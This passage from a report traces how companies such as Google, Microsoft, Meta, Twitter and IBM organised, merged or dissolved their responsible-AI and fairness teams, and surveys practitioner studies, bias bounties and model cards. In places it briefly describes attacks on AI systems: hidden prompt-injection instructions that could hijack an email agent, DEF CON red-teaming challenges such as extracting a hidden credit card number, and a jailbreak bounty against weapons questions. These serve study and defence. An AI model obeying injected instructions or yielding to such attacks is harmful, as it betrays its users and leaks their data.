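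In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. The reorganisation left other responsible AI work in a separate research unit under James Manyika, according to Fortune (2023). At the time, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune, employees said that Google was making compromises on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT.

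By September 2024 the merged laboratory had a Responsibility and Safety Council. *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* (Belias, 2024) describes the council's task as evaluating Google DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations. The wording closely follows DeepMind's description of its committee two years earlier, including the aim of helping teams "pioneer responsibly and safeguard against harm". The council therefore looks like the old committee, renamed and serving a much larger laboratory.

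The exact date of the change is unknown. Google DeepMind sent its safety policies to the British government in October 2023, and a machine-written summary in AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Google DeepMind)* refers to a "Responsible AI Council". The term could be an intermediate name, a different Google body or a mistake.

The merger mattered more than the name. In 2021 Google's council of senior executives had claimed authority over the launch of large language models. After 2023 the reviewers of Google's most advanced models worked in the laboratory that built them. This gives reviewers better access to test results and to the scientists who understand them, but it also means they judge the work of close colleagues, in a company that is trying to keep up with its rivals.

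Google's 2026 progress report describes another body, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which "approves model releases". Separate reviewers handle the many applications built on the models. An Artificial General Intelligence Futures Council, made up of senior managers and board members of Google's parent company, Alphabet, offers recommendations on long-term risks and benefits. The report's account of governance does not mention the Responsibility and Safety Council, which may have changed its name again or may still examine research while the forum handles launches. In either case, Google has kept review close to the laboratory, but an outsider cannot easily tell which group would have to refuse approval.

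### IBM outside the frontier race

IBM sells AI to other businesses but does not compete to build the most capable models, and its AI Ethics Board, made up of employees, still follows the older pattern. Staff in each business unit, whom IBM calls focal points, look for ethical problems in projects and refer the difficult ones to the board.

Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and a co-chair of the board, testified beside Sam Altman to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. She asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risks, while Altman proposed licences for the most capable models. Each recommended more or less the kind of review that suited their own company's business.

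IBM signed the same May 2024 commitments on frontier risk as Microsoft. But it had less need to rebuild its ethics board around that risk, because a customer's claims-processing software raises many of the same questions in 2026 as in 2019.

The board's influence is hard to measure. In June 2020, IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition, the kind of decision an ethics board might hope for. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, announced it in a letter to Congress on racial justice, during nationwide protests over police violence. Public pressure and IBM's weak market position may have influenced the decision as much as the board's advice.

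### Evidence that reviews changed launches

The review counts from Microsoft and Google measure activity, not outcomes. An office that reviewed 450 sensitive uses would report the same total whether it approved all of them or refused 50. Microsoft's transparency report gives no number for refusals, and Google's figure of more than 500 reviews doesn't show how many ended in refusal.

One of Microsoft's case studies covers Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, which went through a sensitive-use review before its general release in June 2026. The reviewers and the AI Red Team were concerned that hidden instructions in a web page or message could hijack it. The released version asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. It also refuses to rate individual employees or profile people by protected characteristics.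 These refusals address the same concerns about discrimination and rights that led companies to set up review offices.

A review of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, found that users might leave out important facts. Someone with calf pain might not think to mention a recent long flight, which can cause a blood clot. Microsoft designed the product to ask follow-up questions and first released it only to selected adults in the United States.

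In response to child-safety tests of MAI-Image-1, an image generator, the developers made its filter stricter, even though it would then block some harmless pictures.

These examples show that products changed during development, but not who insisted on the changes. The health team might have added follow-up questions without any review, because good doctors ask them. Microsoft also chose the examples, and each ended in a launch. The California face recognition deal that Microsoft turned down before 2021 is still the stronger evidence of a review stopping something.

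There is even less evidence for catastrophic risk. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July 2026 that the company "would not be launching" a model that reached a critical capability level without suitable safeguards. She added that no model had reached that point, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. Microsoft has made a similar promise to pause, and its published framework gives no example of a pause. Reviewers may have delayed models in private, since a company has little reason to advertise a product it held back. The best-documented test of a frontier release board is still the case in India, where Microsoft went ahead without the board.

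## Fairness and ethics teams: records of reorganisation

A company rule sent projects to Microsoft's review office, but fairness and ethics teams usually had to persuade colleagues to ask for help. This made the teams easier to break up when a company wanted to save money or ship generative AI products quickly. Between September 2022 and November 2023, Meta, Twitter and Microsoft closed four of them. Twitter dismissed the affected staff, while Meta and Microsoft moved most of theirs to other jobs, often in product groups. Google kept more of its responsible AI staff together but has repeatedly changed who manages them.

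### Meta's Responsible Innovation team

Margaret Stewart, a vice president at Facebook, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018. It had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics specialists. They worked with outside privacy experts, academics and users to find ethical problems in new products and updates to old ones, as Taylor (2022) reports in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*.

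Meta disbanded the team in September 2022, a year after Stewart published a post explaining why she was optimistic about it. In July the company had reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and Mark Zuckerberg had said that teams were "going to shrink". Meta told the Wall Street Journal that it was still committed to the team's goals. It planned to reassign most of the members but did not guarantee everyone a job.

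Six months later, most of the team's members were still at Meta and worked directly with product teams, the company told Bove. The team therefore counts as absorbed, but only because its people moved. No other unit is known to have taken over its job of looking for ethical problems across all of Meta's products. Meta's statement would be true even if an engineer who once did that job for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp had moved to improving a single feature of one app.

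### Twitter's machine learning ethics team

Rumman Chowdhury, an engineering director, led Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, known as META but unrelated to the company Meta. The team was unusually open about its employer's faults. When users noticed that Twitter's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces, Twitter let the team publish details of the bias it found, according to a copy of Wired's *Elon Musk Has Fired Twitter’s ‘Ethical AI’ Team*.

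Musk took over Twitter on 27 October 2022, and by 4 November the company's machine learning ethics team was gone. Gizmodo found posts from around half a dozen members who said they had lost their jobs, so the team had at least about that many people. The Quint quotes Joan Deitchman, a senior manager, as confirming, "Yep, the team is gone."

Twitter gave no reason for closing this team. Musk defended the layoffs of about half the workforce by saying that the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Chowdhury suspected that ideology also played a part. In a remark published by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), a Harvard research centre where she had become a fellow, she said that people misunderstood ethics teams as part of a "woke liberal agenda" when they were doing scientific work. She may have been right about Musk's motives, but he also cut the staff who curated news and trends on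 the site, so the company might have closed her team anyway to save money quickly.

The team had been studying whether Twitter's systems penalised some political viewpoints unfairly. Chowdhury told Wired that its work had been on hold until the takeover, while Bove describes members rushing to publish months of research before Musk arrived. Both accounts could be true if the company had stopped changing its products but researchers could still write up what they knew. This is the clearest case of a dissolved team because no other unit took over the team's tasks.

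### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

The Ethics and Society team was part of Microsoft's AI organisation. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Their job was to help product teams apply the Office of Responsible AI's general principles. A former member quoted in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* said the team wrote rules where none existed.

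One of the team's tools was a role-playing game called Judgment Call. Each player received a stakeholder, an ethical principle and a star rating, and wrote an imaginary product review from the stakeholder's point of view. A designer might have to write a one-star review of a hiring tool as someone it had rejected. Steph Ballard, whose work at Microsoft now extends to frontier risks, was first author of a 2019 paper on the game.

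Before they lost their jobs, the team's last members were studying the risks of adding OpenAI's models to Microsoft's products. They tested Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium could produce images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. In a memo, they proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace where users could buy those artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in test countries in October 2022. Microsoft said it had changed the product in response to the memo.

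In the same month, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, the corporate vice president responsible for it, told the members that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused, but said of the team, "It's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving." Most members moved elsewhere in Microsoft, and those who stayed on the team found it hard to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, Montgomery told them in a video call that the company was eliminating the team.

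The team shrank from 30 people in 2020 to seven after the October reorganisation, though some of the 23 may have left before then. The March layoffs, which attracted most of the attention, appear to have affected fewer people than the reorganisation. Microsoft told Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI. That is compatible with everything the employees said, because they objected to the loss of a central group that could take a problem from one product and look for it in others.

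Microsoft's case has better evidence about motive than the others because a recording of the October meeting leaked. In it, Montgomery explained the decision to the people it affected and gave speed as the main reason. Publicly, the company gave a different reason, that responsible AI works better inside engineering teams. Managers may have believed that too, but it doesn't explain the timing of the decision.

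### Meta's Responsible AI team

Meta had a second team, Responsible AI, which included the fairness specialists who built Fairness Flow. In 2022 Meta began to decentralise the team and tied its staff more closely to product design groups, according to Bove. In March 2023 the team's director, Esteban Arcaute, said that responsible AI "continues to be a priority at Meta". Business Insider reported that year that layoffs had left the team greatly diminished.

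In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had split up what was left of its Responsible AI team. According to Verdict, most members went to the generative AI group, which Meta had formed that February to develop products, and the rest went to the division that builds its AI infrastructure. A Meta spokesperson said the change would let the company "better scale to meet our future needs".

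Meta's Responsible AI staff had consulted policy specialists and people with direct experience of the harms they were studying. O'Donnell (2023) pointed out in *Meta sheds dedicated Responsible AI team in human resources re-shuffle* that Meta had not said whether they would continue to do this in their new jobs. The transfer could have helped them, since changing how a chatbot behaves requires working with the people who train it. But it also put most of them in a group whose main purpose was to release generative AI products.

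Meta's Responsible AI and Responsible Innovation teams both count as absorbed. Responsible Innovation closed during a slump in revenue, before ChatGPT was released, while the Responsible AI closure moved people into the fastest-growing part of the company. There is no sign that any of the four teams at Meta, Twitter and Microsoft lost staff or budget to catastrophic-risk work. Staff who moved because of large language models went to help build products.

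### Google's Ethical AI team, 2020–2021

Google's best-known dispute over responsible AI was already about large language models. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the company's Ethical AI research team, wrote a paper with several colleagues on the dangers of such models, including their energy use, the prejudices in their training text and how easily readers mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google executives demanded that Gebru retract the paper or remove the names of the Google employees who wrote it.

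In early December Gebru said that Google had fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two weeks later a group of Google's AI researchers sent managers a long list of demands for new policies and leaders (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). In January the company locked Mitchell out of its network.

On 18 February 2021, Google put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI research and engineering. She took over the Ethical AI team and groups that worked on fairness in machine learning, computer vision, language processing and products. Megan Kacholia, the executive who had dismissed Gebru, no longer managed these researchers. Croak reported to Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI.

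Google fired Mitchell the next day. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by copying confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had reportedly used a program to search her messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru.

Croak was an engineer who had worked on the reliability of Google's services and on public Wi-Fi for India's railways. She wanted researchers and engineers to develop methods together, so that Google could "proudly say that our systems are behaving in responsible ways", according to The Org. In the video announcing her appointment, she acknowledged that the field was divided, asking, "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?"

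The reorganisation gave the fairness groups a single leader and probably protected some of them from being overlooked. But Google had lost both leaders of the Ethical AI team, which had criticised its most important technology. Gebru founded the independent Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021, and Alex Hanna later joined her. Mitchell went to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the team's work continued outside Google, and its remaining staff joined a larger group with a more cooperative purpose.

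### The move into Google DeepMind

Croak's group stayed in Google Research when Google created Google DeepMind in 2023, but in April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in *Building for our AI future* that responsible AI teams in Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He added that other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety, where Google was investing more in testing. Trust and Safety had already taken in most of the Responsible Innovation team.

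Pichai was also concentrating the development of large models in Google DeepMind, so the responsible AI teams would have been separated from that work if they had stayed in Research. A researcher who finds that a model gives worse medical answers to some groups of users can do more about it before training ends than after the model is in dozens of products. Pichai expected the move to make responsibility clearer and improve the exchange of information between models, products and users.

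He did not say how many people would move or which problems they would work on. Google DeepMind already had its own ethics and safety staff, and the newcomers had to fit in with them.

### The transfer to global affairs

In August 2026 Google decided to move DeepMind's responsibility unit into global affairs, the division that runs Google's lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) put the unit's size at about 90 people and the date of the move in early September.

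According to Drecksler (2026) in *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team*, most of what outsiders know about the move comes from a Wall Street Journal report by Erin Woo, who had seen the internal email announcing it. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also studies how people interact with chatbots and how the conversations affect them psychologically.

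Google DeepMind was changing its leadership at the time. On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, told employees that Demis Hassabis would hand over daily management to Koray Kavukcuoglu and become the laboratory's chair. Kavukcuoglu would lead frontier research, the Gemini models (Google's main family) and the Gemini app. Dean, to whom Croak had reported in 2021, was leaving to start a company. Neither message mentioned the responsibility unit. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes the unit's transfer as part of a wider effort to integrate DeepMind with the rest of Google, so the change of leaders may have made the move easier without causing it.

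Members of the unit objected that they would become less independent and see less of what the Gemini developers were doing. They feared they would then not know which research questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, but managers refused. Google replied that many teams worked on AI safety and responsibility, and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their influence on models and products.

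The objection about access is the easier one to assess. In July, Google DeepMind's Helen King had told Axios for *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* that Google ran its biological risk evaluations throughout development. Testing throughout development requires testers to know when developers have changed a model and what the change is meant to improve. If a new training method makes a model much better at planning laboratory work, for example, last month's test results may be out of date. A formal right to test every model would not be enough if nobody told the testers about the new method. Good access rules could solve this, but Google has not published any for the unit.

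Independence is harder to judge because both locations have drawbacks. Inside the laboratory, the testers ultimately answered to the people who wanted to release the models. Global affairs is further from that pressure, but its lobbyists have an interest in how dangerous Google's models appear to governments. A manager there might want to soften an alarming result just before a debate on new laws. No one has reported such a case, but the unit had been there for only about three months by December 2026, and no public account of its access or work since the transfer has appeared.

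Google has placed this kind of work in global affairs before. According to OODA Loop, its Responsible Innovation team belonged to the division's Office of Compliance and Integrity until Google broke the team up. But the 2026 move is difficult to reconcile with Pichai's reasoning in 2024, when he wanted responsible AI staff close to the models. The company has now moved them somewhat further from the models to bring its responsibility teams together.

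### What the unit inherited from earlier teams

The record only partly supports tracing the 90-person unit to Google's fairness teams. Responsible AI researchers moved into Google DeepMind in 2024 and a responsibility unit moved out in 2026, but Google has not published a list of the unit's members or said how many came from Research. Croak's group was meant to reach 200 people, so a unit of 90 probably could not have contained all of it, even if DeepMind had contributed nobody.

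DeepMind had its own people to contribute, including staff who helped write a 2023 paper proposing that developers test models for extreme risks, such as the ability to assist with weapons. The unit's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests probably draw more on that work than on audits of face recognition. These tests require different experts from those audits and, in some cases, access to dangerous information.

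The older teams may have passed on more of their methods. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on responsible AI at Google, told the US Senate that the company's practices for generative AI included identifying possible harms early and adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Testers can use the same basic approach to check whether a system gives racist answers or instructions for making a toxin. The unit's research on the psychological effects of chatbots also resembles the earlier teams' concern with how technology affects its users.

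Google now uses "responsibility" for all of this. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary international disclosure scheme, the company said it tested models for child safety harms and persuasion as well as for offensive cybersecurity and self-proliferation, a model's ability to spread copies of itself. King co-signed the foreword to the company's 2026 responsible AI report, according to AI Magazine (2026). In that report, Google says it concentrates "in particular on agentic and frontier risks".

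On this evidence, Google absorbed the Ethical AI team into Croak's group and then absorbed Croak's group into Google DeepMind. Google hasn't disclosed how many of the same people now do catastrophic-risk tests, so it is unclear whether it also repurposed the teams. Continuity is clearest in the name and some of the methods, and weakest in the fairness work, because none of the accounts of the 2026 transfer lists bias testing among the unit's tasks. Another Google team may still do it.

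### Microsoft Research's fairness group

Microsoft closed Ethics and Society but kept FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI), a research group that studied many of the same problems. FATE has been part of Microsoft Research since the mid-2010s. Its members mainly publish research, and products do not need their approval, so the group does not delay launches. That probably helped it survive, because executives who wanted to launch a chatbot quickly had little to gain by closing it.

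FATE researchers also adapted their subject to generative AI. Hanna Wallach, a senior member of the group, co-wrote a 2023 Microsoft paper on measuring harms automatically. In the paper's method, specialists define a harm and outline conversations likely to bring it out. A language model then simulates a user in conversation with the product being tested, and another model scores the product's answers according to the specialists' guidelines.

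If the product gives harmful answers in 20 of 1,000 conversations, its measured rate is 2 percent, and engineers can see whether the next version does better. People could never read enough conversations to repeat this test every time the product changed. But the scoring model can make mistakes too, perhaps the same ones as the product, so researchers still have to compare its scores with human judgements.

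In a 2025 position paper, Wallach and colleagues argued that many evaluations of generative AI go wrong when researchers choose what to count. They proposed separating the broad idea, its explicit definition, the instrument that measures it and the resulting numbers. A researcher interested in stereotyping, for example, might count insulting words and miss a chatbot whose stories contain no insults but always make the nurse a woman and the surgeon a man. The researcher first has to decide whether stereotyping includes such patterns, and then design a test that can find them.

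The paper covers measurements of a model's capabilities as well as its social harms, so its advice also applies to catastrophic risk. "Help with a biological weapon" could mean supplying a fact, saving an expert a week or guiding a beginner through the whole process. Two laboratories that choose different definitions can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Fairness researchers had spent years arguing about how to measure ideas that people define differently, so FATE could contribute here without becoming a biosecurity team.

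FATE was still publishing in 2025, but it could not replace Ethics and Society. Product teams can learn from a paper how to measure a problem, but they still need someone to call when a launch is two weeks away.

### From a bias bounty to public red-teaming

Twitter's team left behind a method that others could use. Technology companies have long run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find security flaws. In the summer of 2021, Chowdhury's team ran a similar contest for finding bias, in connection with the hacker conference DEF CON.

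The contest examined Twitter's photo-cropping system, which scored each part of a picture by how likely people were to look there and cropped the picture around the highest score. Twitter released the code and asked entrants to show whom the system might harm. Judges awarded points for the seriousness of the harm, the number of people it could affect and the quality of the evidence.

Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won the $3,500 first prize. He generated artificial faces and altered them step by step to see what raised their scores. The system tended to give higher scores to faces that were slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found that it could cut out people with white or grey hair and favoured English text over Arabic. Twitter's own researchers had concentrated on race and gender, so the entrants found problems they had not measured. By then Twitter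 had begun to show most photos in full on phones.

Chowdhury and Jutta Williams, who had worked with her on the contest, started a volunteer project in October 2022 to run more bias bounties. They later co-founded Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI. In August 2023 it helped run a much larger event at DEF CON, with support from the White House. Over a weekend, 2,244 people tested eight language models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic in more than 17,000 conversations.

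This was public red-teaming, in which ordinary people as well as specialists try to make a system misbehave. Participants had 50 minutes at a laptop and a choice of 21 challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number, getting a model to invent a political event or making it treat groups of people differently. One student persuaded a model to agree that 9 plus 10 makes 21.

The event kept the bounty's main idea, that outsiders with varied experience will notice things a company's staff have missed, but lost some of the precision. Kulynych had the code and could make small changes to a face thousands of times, while visitors to DEF CON could only type prompts and read the replies. A single bad reply shows that a failure is possible, but researchers need repeated measurements, like those in Microsoft's 2023 paper, to estimate how often it occurs.

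The original concern with bias also survived. In late 2024 Humane Intelligence worked with Singapore's government on a challenge to find cultural stereotypes in four language models, with participants from nine Asian countries. A tester who speaks only English would have little chance of recognising a regional stereotype in Thai or Tamil.

Catastrophic risks are less suitable for public contests because most people cannot tell whether a recipe for a pathogen would work, and an organiser would not want to publish the winning entry. Companies have run more restricted contests instead. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to invited participants who could find one technique that made a protected model answer ten forbidden questions about subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. None of the 183 people it recruited succeeded. HackerOne, which manages bug bounties, worked on both this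 contest and Twitter's. The similarity between the two does not prove that one led to the other, because Anthropic may have taken the idea directly from computer security, as Twitter had. The connection between Twitter's contest and the later events at DEF CON and in Singapore is much clearer, because some of the same people organised them after their old team had gone.

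## What interviews and surveys of practitioners found

Meta and Microsoft both defended closing a central team by saying that responsible AI specialists do more good when they work close to the products. The companies' announcements are weak evidence for that claim. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed practitioners since 2019, and their studies test the claim better, though incompletely.

### The review of 161 studies

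In August 2026 Deng and colleagues published a review of 161 peer-reviewed studies of AI practitioners in industry. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science databases and journals in other fields, and followed citations in both directions until they found no new studies. They left out studies that covered only government developers or academics, and papers that presented a tool without asking practitioners about it.

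The field grew from two papers in 2019 to 49 in 2024, with another 21 by the end of the search in August 2025. Researchers used interviews in 106 studies, with 27 participants on average, and surveys in 28. Only two studies included a controlled experiment. The literature therefore gives a good account of what practitioners think gets in their way, but it can rarely show that removing an obstacle would change a product.

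Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, including Hanna Wallach of its fairness group. Microsoft closed one central ethics team and kept a review office, so it has an interest in how people judge such choices. All nine reviewers had also published studies that qualified for the review. Their conclusions are not favorable to the industry, however.

### What became routine and what still fails

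In the early studies, checking a system for bias usually depended on individual initiative. Developers found problems by chance or ran informal tests after casual conversations at work. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe regular in-house procedures, specialist jobs and free software, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn, that teams adapt to their own products. Few companies used to reward documentation, but some practitioners now have it among their performance targets.

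Most of the evidence for this trend comes from comparing different people at different companies. Some of the improvement may only reflect that more people with responsible AI in their job titles were available to interview by 2024. Vaast, whom Deng and colleagues cite, avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought that people around them had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

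In more than 120 of the 161 papers, researchers found that practitioners lacked the necessary expertise. Some tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded a person's sex, although a first name or occupation can still reveal it. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them and used the results to argue that their model was fair.

Fairness measures can disagree, so someone who knows only one of them can miss a problem that another would reveal. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 50 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. A lender approves 30 people from each group, all of whom would repay. The approval rates are equal, so the lender passes a test for "disparate impact". But it rejected 20 people in the first group who would have repaid and none in the second, so it fails a test for "equal opportunity".

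More than 120 papers also mention companies giving responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. The number of papers doesn't show how many companies have the problem or how severe it is, but the complaint appears throughout 2019 to 2025. Practitioners at startups had even more trouble getting support than those at large companies. Regulation helped because staff could present a fairness or privacy check as something the company needed to sell its product.

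### People who carried the work without authority

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, most of them in the United States. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and eleven did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. The volunteers had trouble explaining this work in their performance reviews. To get attention, one interviewee sent colleagues screenshots of an algorithm's bad results. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

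A few interviewees described stress, and some had left their organisations within a year. One of the researchers, Rumman Chowdhury, then at the consulting firm Accenture, later led an official team at Twitter. Its members were paid for the work instead of volunteering, but this did not protect them when the company changed hands.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that official responsible AI jobs did not carry much authority. It drew on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former responsible AI staff at technology and consulting companies. Product teams were usually friendly, and some colleagues were keen to help. But the ethics staff could rarely require anything, so they looked for sympathetic managers and tried not to ask engineers for too much time. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams she was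 there to help them make a better product.

A director at a large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms. His reason was partly practical: "It's not possible for small teams to keep on auditing the entirety of products."

Reorganisations especially harmed work that depended on personal relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had already tried. Such disruption helps explain how Meta lost the function of its Responsible Innovation team even though it kept most of the team's members. Product managers who used to call a specialist may no longer know where she works after she is reassigned, or whether advising them is still her job.

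Individual practitioners were also under pressure. An interviewee whom Ali and colleagues call Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before or after a launch and have no protection if he reported it. Deng and colleagues found similar strain in recent studies. Understaffing remains a major cause of burnout, as practitioners take on tasks outside their roles to keep the work going and some of their colleagues choose projects with more resources.

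### Red-teaming for generative AI

Companies now rely heavily on red-teaming to check generative AI before release. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or were close to it. The interviewees included company testers, contractors, engineers who tested part-time and university researchers. Their average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience.

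Participants still tested for older concerns. Two looked for racial and religious bias, and others looked for false information or for answers that could mislead schoolchildren. But early research with users had largely disappeared. Responsible AI specialists had promoted it as a way to learn who might be harmed and how. When Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were protecting, the testers gave vague answers. One said teenagers, and another said only the consumers on her company's shopping platform.

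Most testing began after developers had built the software, sometimes just before release, when serious findings were expensive to address. On the fifth day of one exercise, a manager hinted that the testers should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later. Another team broke into a weather prediction system and paused its sensors. The leaders had liked the team's earlier, more entertaining fake disaster reports, but they were furious about this result and ordered the testers to stop.

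Some tests were also very narrow. A risk specialist received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online shopping company said their employer aimed to be "the second least" compliant on AI safety, so that regulators would notice another company first. The list of terms reflects Chinese censorship, but a company anywhere could test only for what its regulator checks.

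Red-teaming seems to have inherited the low status of earlier ethics work, which managers often left to women and junior staff. In one project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. A woman at a technology company said her managers had gradually given women all the checking of AI-generated pornography, after men complained about its effect on them or left. Only two of the study's 17 participants were women, so this account needs corroboration from other companies. Several testers said they received no psychological help with disturbing material.

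Ren and colleagues compared two kinds of work but did not trace people or budgets moving from fairness teams to red teams. Their participants mostly tested ordinary commercial products. A biologist who checks whether a frontier model could help make a weapon may have far more standing than an intern working from a list of keywords.

### Central teams and product groups

When Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, it said most of the staff would still support responsible AI efforts across the company (Reuters, 2023). Layoffs had already shrunk the team, so even a researcher with full access to Meta would have struggled to separate the effects of the breakup from those of the layoffs.

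The best argument for embedding specialists in product groups is that a specialist who attends the group's weekly meetings can object before anyone has written code. Several people who spoke to Ali and colleagues said their advice worked well when a team asked for it at the idea stage. Too often, the team came to them after training the model, when a major change would delay the launch.

Discussing ethical risks early can change decisions. In *Making the Right Thing* (2025), practitioners used a structured tool to compare several ideas for AI products at once, weighing ethical risks alongside commercial goals, and rejected some ideas mainly on ethical grounds. In ordinary projects, ethical concerns tend to come up informally and are set aside to meet deadlines.

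*Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (2026) is a field study of a large Norwegian financial organisation where data scientists stopped acting as internal consultants and became full members of a team developing a new AI system. The team then depended less on outsiders. But a separate, permanent product team was to take over the system, and adoption was harder because the two teams had different plans and sat in different places. The study was about data scientists, but a central ethics team has the same difficulty whenever it recommends a change that someone else has to make.

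The argument for central teams is that their members don't work for the manager whose launch they may need to delay. Specialists in product groups told Rakova and colleagues that they often had to express their results as clicks, new users or "churn", the rate at which customers leave. For example, a specialist might improve a shopping assistant for customers who write in a regional dialect, raising the share of them who are satisfied from 60 to 80 percent. If they are 2 percent of all customers, overall satisfaction rises by only 0.4 percentage points, which the product group will hardly notice even though a fairness team would consider it a good year's work.

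Working closely with developers can also narrow a specialist's search for faults. One of the testers in China said that colleagues who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for faults where the developers expected them.

A company cannot count on product staff to raise ethical questions by themselves. Many of the practitioners interviewed for *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) answered such questions by referring to the law, company policy or the business practices of their own role. Some saw AI agents as neutral tools and left the ethics to the user. A lone specialist might struggle in such a group. But people who look to company policy will probably follow a clear rule, and a company needs a central office to write it.

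Moving specialists into product groups gives them better information and earlier access, but no power to insist on anything, so the interviews don't support the claim that they have more effect there. The interviews offer little support for the old central teams either, since many central staff described being consulted late or ignored. A fair test would measure the same specialists' influence before and after a move, which none of these researchers did.

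Deng and colleagues recommend that companies build responsible AI into ordinary product reviews and launch checks, and also give particular staff clear responsibility, their own resources and a way to take disputes to senior managers. Most of the reviewers work at Microsoft, whose compulsory reviews already resemble this, which matters when weighing the recommendation. But it also fits what interviewees at other companies asked for. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held, several groups went further and proposed a veto that nobody could overrule, available at many levels from individual employees to outside board members.

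### Who agreed to talk

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because they had signed confidentiality agreements or because company lawyers had advised them not to take part. It is hard to know which way this skews the results, because unhappy employees may be more willing to talk, but those with the worst experiences may also have the most to lose by talking.

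Practitioners who agree to interviews usually need anonymity. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) describes employers, job titles and locations only in general terms, because the field is so small that details could identify someone. This is fair to the participants, but it means outsiders can't match an interview to a particular closure or tell whether several studies rely on the same few people.

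Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia. The review gives conflicting figures for the share of studies with American participants, about 80 percent in one place and 38 percent in another. Where participants live can affect their answers. In one comparison that Deng and colleagues cite, American technology workers worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese workers hoped it would reduce income gaps between regions.

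Vaast's repeated interviews are a rare attempt to follow people over time, but Vaast followed individuals, who may change jobs, rather than a team. A researcher would probably have to spend months inside a company to see what happens to a fairness team after a reorganisation, and few companies allow that. Most of the 161 studies also concern older predictive systems. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places where researchers still need to study how this work is done.

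## Model cards: studies of published documents

Anyone can read the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish with their models, whereas the daily work of their responsible AI staff is not public. These reports grew out of the model card, which nine researchers proposed mainly to show which groups of people a model served badly. Model cards spread widely, but their subject has changed. Anthropic published a card of more than 200 pages in September 2026, and about three of those pages cover tests for stereotypes about social groups.

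### The nine headings of 2019

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues asked developers to attach a one- to two-page record to every trained model they released. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google, including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who both left in the disputes of 2020 and 2021. The researchers compared the card to the datasheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. Buyers of face analysis or hiring software got nothing similar, so the software's biases came to light only after they had harmed people.

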